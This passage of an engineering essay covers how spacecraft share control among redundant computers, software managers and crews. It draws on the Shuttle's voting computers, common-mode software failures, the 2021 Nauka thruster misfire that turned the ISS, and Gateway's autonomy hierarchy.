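Suppose a clogged filter and a faulty sensor are equally likely, and inspecting the filter gives the right answer nine times in ten. If the filter looks clean, the chance that it is clogged falls from 50 to 10 percent. If nobody has inspected it, the chance stays at 50 percent. An assistant that treated "no clog reported" as "no clog" would greatly overestimate the chance that the sensor was at fault, and the crew might replace a good sensor while the air got worse. The assistant should therefore tell the crew that nobody has inspected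 the filter, that the two causes are still equally likely, and that removing one panel to look would resolve most of the uncertainty. This rule too rests on engineering judgement, since no experiment seems to have compared ways of telling a crew what information an assistant lacks.

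## Control shared among several computers and spacecraft

Most crewed spacecraft carry several flight computers in case one fails, and these spacecraft often dock with others that have their own computers. An astronaut who doubts an AI assistant's advice can look for more evidence before acting, but conflicting steering commands from flight computers may have to be resolved in a fraction of a second. Designers therefore have to decide before the flight which computer's command the spacecraft will follow.

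### How the Space Shuttle's computers voted

The Space Shuttle, which flew from 1981 to 2011, had five identical computers. During launch and landing, four of them ran the same conventional program in step with one another:

1. Hundreds of times a second, each computer waited until the others had reached the same point in the program.
2. All four read the sensors at the same moment, so that they started from the same data.
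3. Each one calculated the commands and compared its results with the others'.
4. Each sent its command to a separate channel of the hydraulic unit that moved a control surface on the wing. If one channel pushed the wrong way, the other three overpowered it.

When one computer's results differed from the rest, the others stopped using its data and a warning light came on. The crew then decided whether to switch it off. The remaining three could outvote one more faulty computer. After that, the last two could detect a disagreement but could not identify which computer was wrong.

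Computers that are working correctly can also disagree. *Murphy Was an Optimist* (Kevin Driscoll, 2010) describes a case from May 2008, when a Space Shuttle was on the launch pad. A cracked part in a data unit produced a signal that different computers read differently. The four computers split three to one, and soon afterwards the remaining three split two to one. None of them had failed, so simple voting would have excluded good computers one after another.

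The remedy is for the computers to exchange the data they received and agree on it before they calculate anything. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that, if a faulty computer can send different data to different computers and the messages can't be authenticated, tolerating *f* faulty computers takes at least 3*f* + 1 computers. Tolerating one faulty computer therefore takes four, whereas an ordinary majority vote needs only three.

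### Mistakes that every copy shares

Voting works well when computers break independently. Suppose each of three computers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight, and any two failures would destroy the spacecraft. The chance of losing it is about

3 × (1/1,000)² = 3 in a million.

Suppose the program contains an error with a 1 in 10,000 chance of showing up on that flight. If it did, all three computers would produce the same wrong output. This risk is more than 30 times the risk from broken computers, and adding a fourth computer running the same program would not reduce it.

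The first Ariane 5 rocket, which carried no crew, went out of control in June 1996 because its main and spare guidance units both failed. They ran the same program, and both shut down within a tenth of a second of each other when a number was too large for the space the programmers had given it.

Bayt calls this "the most insidious failure mode" in NASA's deep-space rules. Restoring everything may require restarting the flight computers, which can take longer than the time available before the failure causes harm. Each programme has three ways to deal with the danger.

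The preferred solution is a backup that the error cannot affect, such as separately written software. If there is time, designers can instead plan to restart or repair the software before anyone is harmed. Otherwise the programme can accept the risk, but it must justify doing so and still provide a way to recover the software. Bayt mentions "blackout zones", parts of a flight in which no recovery would be quick enough.

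The same spacecraft may need all three. A 30-second restart works well for a program that controls the cabin's air supply, but it is useless for a lander that will hit the ground in eight seconds. For that part of the descent, the designers need a second program or have to accept the risk. A second program also needs its own wiring. Bayt points out that two different systems will fail together if something cuts a conduit that carries power to both.

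The Shuttle's fifth computer was a backup that ran a smaller program written by a different company. It tracked the flight using the same data as the four main computers, but it did not vote. If the four main computers failed together, the commander or pilot could press a button on the hand controller to give the backup control. No crew pressed that button in flight on any of the Shuttle's 135 missions.

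Giving that decision to a person made sense because when two programs disagree, as with two computers, neither has a majority. Two correct programs may also calculate slightly different commands, so a small difference need not mean that either is wrong. The crew could compare both programs with their instruments, but they had to recognise the failure in time, and the backup program had no spare computer.

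The backup also introduced a fault that led NASA to call off the first Shuttle launch attempt, on 10 April 1981. The four main computers agreed with each other, but a timing error at start-up had put them slightly out of step with the data the backup expected, so it could not follow them. The Shuttle flew two days later. Jack Garman, who had listed the alarms for Apollo 11, explained in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (1981) that the error had a 1 in 67 chance of appearing each time engineers started the computers.

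Separately written programs can share mistakes too, because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program without consulting each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million test cases, and in 1,255 of these, two or more versions failed together, far more than chance would produce if their errors were independent. Learned systems would probably have the same weakness, since two neural networks trained on the same simulated failures would both lack training on whatever the simulator left out.

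### Nauka turns the station over

On 29 July 2021, two conventional programs on joined spacecraft worked against each other in controlling the International Space Station's orientation. Nauka, a 20-tonne Russian laboratory module with its own engines, had docked automatically with the Zvezda module at 9:29 a.m. Eastern time. About three hours later, as cosmonauts prepared to open the hatch, Nauka's thrusters began to fire. SpaceNews reported that the firing began at 12:34 p.m. and that the station lost attitude control eight minutes later, while NASA says controllers noticed the firing at 12:45.

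Zebulon Scoville, the flight director in Houston, had come in on his day off to watch the docking and had taken over from a colleague who had a meeting. Gohd (2021), in *Space station situation with Russian module misfire more serious than stated*, reports that Scoville's first sign of trouble was two warning messages, which he thought might be a mistake. He soon realised that Nauka was pulling against its connection to the station.

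The station automatically fired thrusters on Zvezda to hold its position. Engineers had designed the Shuttle's wing controls so that three channels could always overpower one, but nobody had designed the contest between Zvezda's thrusters and Nauka's. A thruster's turning effect is its force multiplied by its leverage, the distance between its line of push and the station's centre of mass, and Nauka had the advantage. In posts that appear in SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire That Changed ISS Attitude* (2021), Scoville wrote that the station had brought "a knife to a gun fight". He also described a switch to thrusters on a Progress cargo ship, which had more force and better leverage. The Register (2021) reported that the Progress thrusters also fired automatically.

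Nobody could immediately command Nauka to stop. It had docked so recently that controllers had not yet set up a way to send it commands through the station. It could receive commands only from ground stations in Russia, and its next pass over them was about 70 minutes away.

Nauka's thrusters stopped after about 15 minutes. SpaceNews reported that day that Russian controllers had turned them off, which seems inconsistent with the missing command link. Scoville said he did not know why they had stopped. The station regained control of its attitude at 1:29 p.m., and controllers later blocked Nauka's thrusters from firing again.

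By then the station had turned one and a half times, stopped upside down and turned half a revolution back. NASA first announced a tilt of 45 degrees, an estimate from the opening minutes, and five days later corrected it to about 540 degrees. The crew felt nothing, because the station never turned faster than 0.56 degrees a second, a speed at which 540 degrees would take 16 minutes. Radio contact dropped out twice for a few minutes. NASA found no damage and said the crew had never been in danger, but Scoville had declared a spacecraft emergency for the first time in his career.

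Russian officials gave different explanations of the cause. Vladimir Solovyov, who directed flights of the Russian segment, said a brief software failure had triggered a command to withdraw. Sergei Krikalev, who ran Russia's crewed programmes, said the control system had operated as if Nauka had not yet docked, according to The Moscow Times' *Space Station Docking Mishap Could Have Knock-On Effects* (2021). Dmitry Rogozin, the head of the space agency, suggested that people had relaxed after the docking and an operator might have forgotten that the module would keep adjusting its position. TASS's *Nauka module docking incident caused by guidance algorithms* reports that he later blamed the guidance algorithms. These accounts are compatible if the software was still in its free-flying mode and nobody had switched it out of that mode.

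Russian controllers were in charge of Nauka that afternoon, NASA was responsible for the safety of the whole station, and the commander could act to protect the crew. None of them could use that authority without a command link. For a quarter of an hour, the module's software was able to move the station, although it had no authority to do so.

A sensor on the docking latches could have disabled the thrusters as soon as the latches closed. But if the sensor failed during an approach, it could leave a 20-tonne module drifting towards the station with no way to brake. Designers would want at least two independent signs of docking before the software disabled the thrusters, and a person to check that they were off.

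### Commands to an approaching spacecraft

When an uncrewed spacecraft steers itself towards a crewed one, NASA requires the crew to be able to track its path and send it at least three commands. These are hold, which stops the approach; continue, which resumes it; and break out, which sends the craft away. The rule appears in both the general human-rating standard and the deep-space rules. It applies within the safe zone around either craft, under the same conditions as the rules on crew and remote control.

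This is much less than NASA requires for the crew's own spacecraft, where it does not count choosing among the software's options as manual control. The difference is reasonable because a crew steering another craft remotely has a poor view from it, as the Mir collision showed, and can usually protect itself by stopping the craft or sending it away.

The commands help only if they arrive early enough. Suppose a cargo ship 30 metres away approaches at 0.5 metres per second and can brake at 0.02 metres per second squared. It needs

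0.5² / (2 × 0.02) = 6.25 metres

to stop, so the crew have 47.5 seconds to notice a problem, understand it and send the hold command. That is tight but possible.

The deep-space rules Bayt describes cover what happens after docking, which the general standard does not. The crew must be able to control the arriving craft until it has become part of the combined vehicle, its guidance is safe or out of free-flying mode, and the combined vehicle is controlling its own attitude. When the craft undocks, they must be able to control it until it has left the safe zone. Bayt does not mention Nauka, and the rules would not have applied to a Russian module in Earth orbit, but they would close a gap like the three hours when Nauka's thrusters were live and nobody could command them.

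The deep-space rules require that two crewed spacecraft near each other be able to communicate directly, without a relay through mission control. They also require that a crew on the Moon be able to monitor an uncrewed lander coming down near them and send any commands needed to prevent a catastrophe.

### Gateway's managers

A station built from several countries' modules has to coordinate other systems as well as its thrusters. NASA faced this problem with Gateway, a small station it planned to put in orbit around the Moon. In *A Distributed Hierarchical Framework for Autonomous Spacecraft Control*, Badger, Strawser and Claunch expected Gateway to be empty for 11 months of the year, and sometimes for up to three years. Frank adds that it had to be able to run for 21 days without a crew or contact with Earth.

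The design put a program called the vehicle system manager at the top. Below it, each module had its own manager, and below those were managers for subsystems such as power and life support. A hierarchy like this is for programs that do different jobs and could interfere with each other, while voting suits computers that do the same job.

Badger and colleagues illustrate shared control with a power fault. A circuit trips and cuts power to an air monitor and some experiments. The power manager detects the trip. The life-support manager detects that the monitor has stopped sending data but cannot determine whether it has broken or lost power. Both report to the module manager, which combines the reports and instructs the life-support manager to wait while the power manager resets the circuit.

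If a faulty experiment is drawing too much current, the circuit trips again, and the module manager turns off the experiment before ordering another reset. If the problem is in the module that generates the power, it goes up to the vehicle manager, the only manager that covers both modules.

Managers at the same level may not fetch data from each other. The life-support manager has a record that its air monitor depends on something outside the life-support system, but only the module manager has a record that it depends on the power circuit. This restriction keeps each program simple enough to test and prevents two managers from coordinating a repair on their own that disrupts a third. However, engineers have to find every dependency before the flight. If nobody recorded that the air monitor shared a circuit with the experiments, the module manager could not connect the two reports.

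Each component also checks the data it receives. For example, if a power reading should lie between 0 and 100, a value of 130 will trigger an error. The component can then stop, or switch to a simpler method that keeps the equipment safe but performs less well. Such checks catch impossible values more easily than plausible false ones, so they might well have missed the false reading behind the 2015 ammonia alarm.

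*Trustworthy Autonomy for Gateway Vehicle System Manager* (2023) extends the vehicle manager's coordination to visiting spacecraft. A visiting spacecraft such as Nauka would join the hierarchy when it docked, if its own software allowed it.

### When the crew arrive

Gateway's software would have had to give up much of its control each time a crew came aboard. Badger, Strawser and Claunch propose an "autonomy dial" that changes only the parts of the software that issue commands. The parts that analyse data, make plans and describe the vehicle's state keep running at every setting. For instance, a communications system might run itself while the spacecraft is empty and take commands from the crew during a critical engine burn.

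A program that keeps monitoring while the crew is aboard can take back control more easily when they leave, because it doesn't have to work out months of changes. The departing crew would still need to report any changes that the sensors cannot detect.

In their earlier study of empty spacecraft, Badger and colleagues found that nearly all subsystems have to run at or near full operation for a short time with nobody aboard, as the spacecraft prepares for its crew or shuts down after they leave. The urgency of a fault also depends on whether anyone is aboard. A failed carbon dioxide scrubber can wait for weeks in an empty station, but not in one with four people aboard. If the software still had its empty-station priorities when the crew arrived, it might put the scrubber at the bottom of its repair list.

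Gateway may never test any of this with a crew. In March 2026, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, announced a plan for a base on the Moon's surface (Aviation Week, *NASA Outlines Moon Base Objectives, Challenges*, 2026), and NASA paused Gateway in its existing form. The base will need something similar, because a series of crewed and uncrewed missions will build it up near the south pole (Baird, *Moon Base*, 2026). NASA does not seem to have said publicly whether the base will use Gateway's vehicle manager. The deep-space rules of 2024 still list some Gateway specifications among their standards, but these cover power and electromagnetic interference, not the division of control.

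### One owner, one record and an order of precedence

Nauka would have been harmless if the joined craft had allowed only one program at a time to steer it. Every function that affects a whole vehicle should have a single owner, which may be a person, a program or a group of voting computers that act as one. Nauka's software should own its thrusters before docking, and the station's software should own them afterwards. The change should be complete only when the new owner has successfully sent a command and the old one has confirmed that it has given up control.

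Each owner needs a successor in case it fails, but the two may then try to steer at once. If the station's main attitude computer stops responding and a second one takes over, the first may recover and start steering again. One solution is to make ownership expire. For example, the owner might have to renew its claim every 10 seconds and stop steering if it cannot, while the successor waits 15 seconds before it starts. The two will never steer at once if their clocks agree to within a few seconds, but there will be 5 seconds during the handover when neither steers. At the fastest rate the station turned in 2021, it would rotate 2.8 degrees in that time, which is harmless. A lander could crash during such a gap, so its computers have to run side by side and vote instead.

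The owners also need one shared record of the vehicle's state. Nauka's software treated the module as flying free while the station's software treated it as docked, and each set of thrusters fired accordingly. A shared record, like the one that the 2026 triage prototype keeps separate from its language model, would have exposed the contradiction. But an error in a shared record can mislead everyone who uses it, just as an error in a program affects all four computers running copies of it. If the record wrongly showed an approaching ship as docked, the ship would stop braking. The record should therefore include the source and age of each entry, as the prototype's does, so that people and programs can check it.

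The people and programs sharing control need an agreed ranking for conflicting commands. NASA's rule lets the crew order an approaching craft to hold, but does not specify what the craft should do if mission control orders it to continue. A cautious ranking would put "break out" above "hold" and "hold" above "continue", whoever sent them. This would usually be right, because a needless hold uses only some time and fuel.

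But breaking out is sometimes the more dangerous choice. Close to the station, the departing craft's exhaust could damage solar panels, and for Starliner in 2024 leaving might have been more dangerous than docking. Flight rules could let any party order a break-out beyond, say, 20 metres, but require the crew's agreement inside that distance. Both craft's software would have to follow the same rules. If the station's software ranked the crew's "hold" above every other command while the cargo ship obeyed the latest message it received, a "continue" sent earlier from Earth could arrive after the "hold" and start the ship moving again.
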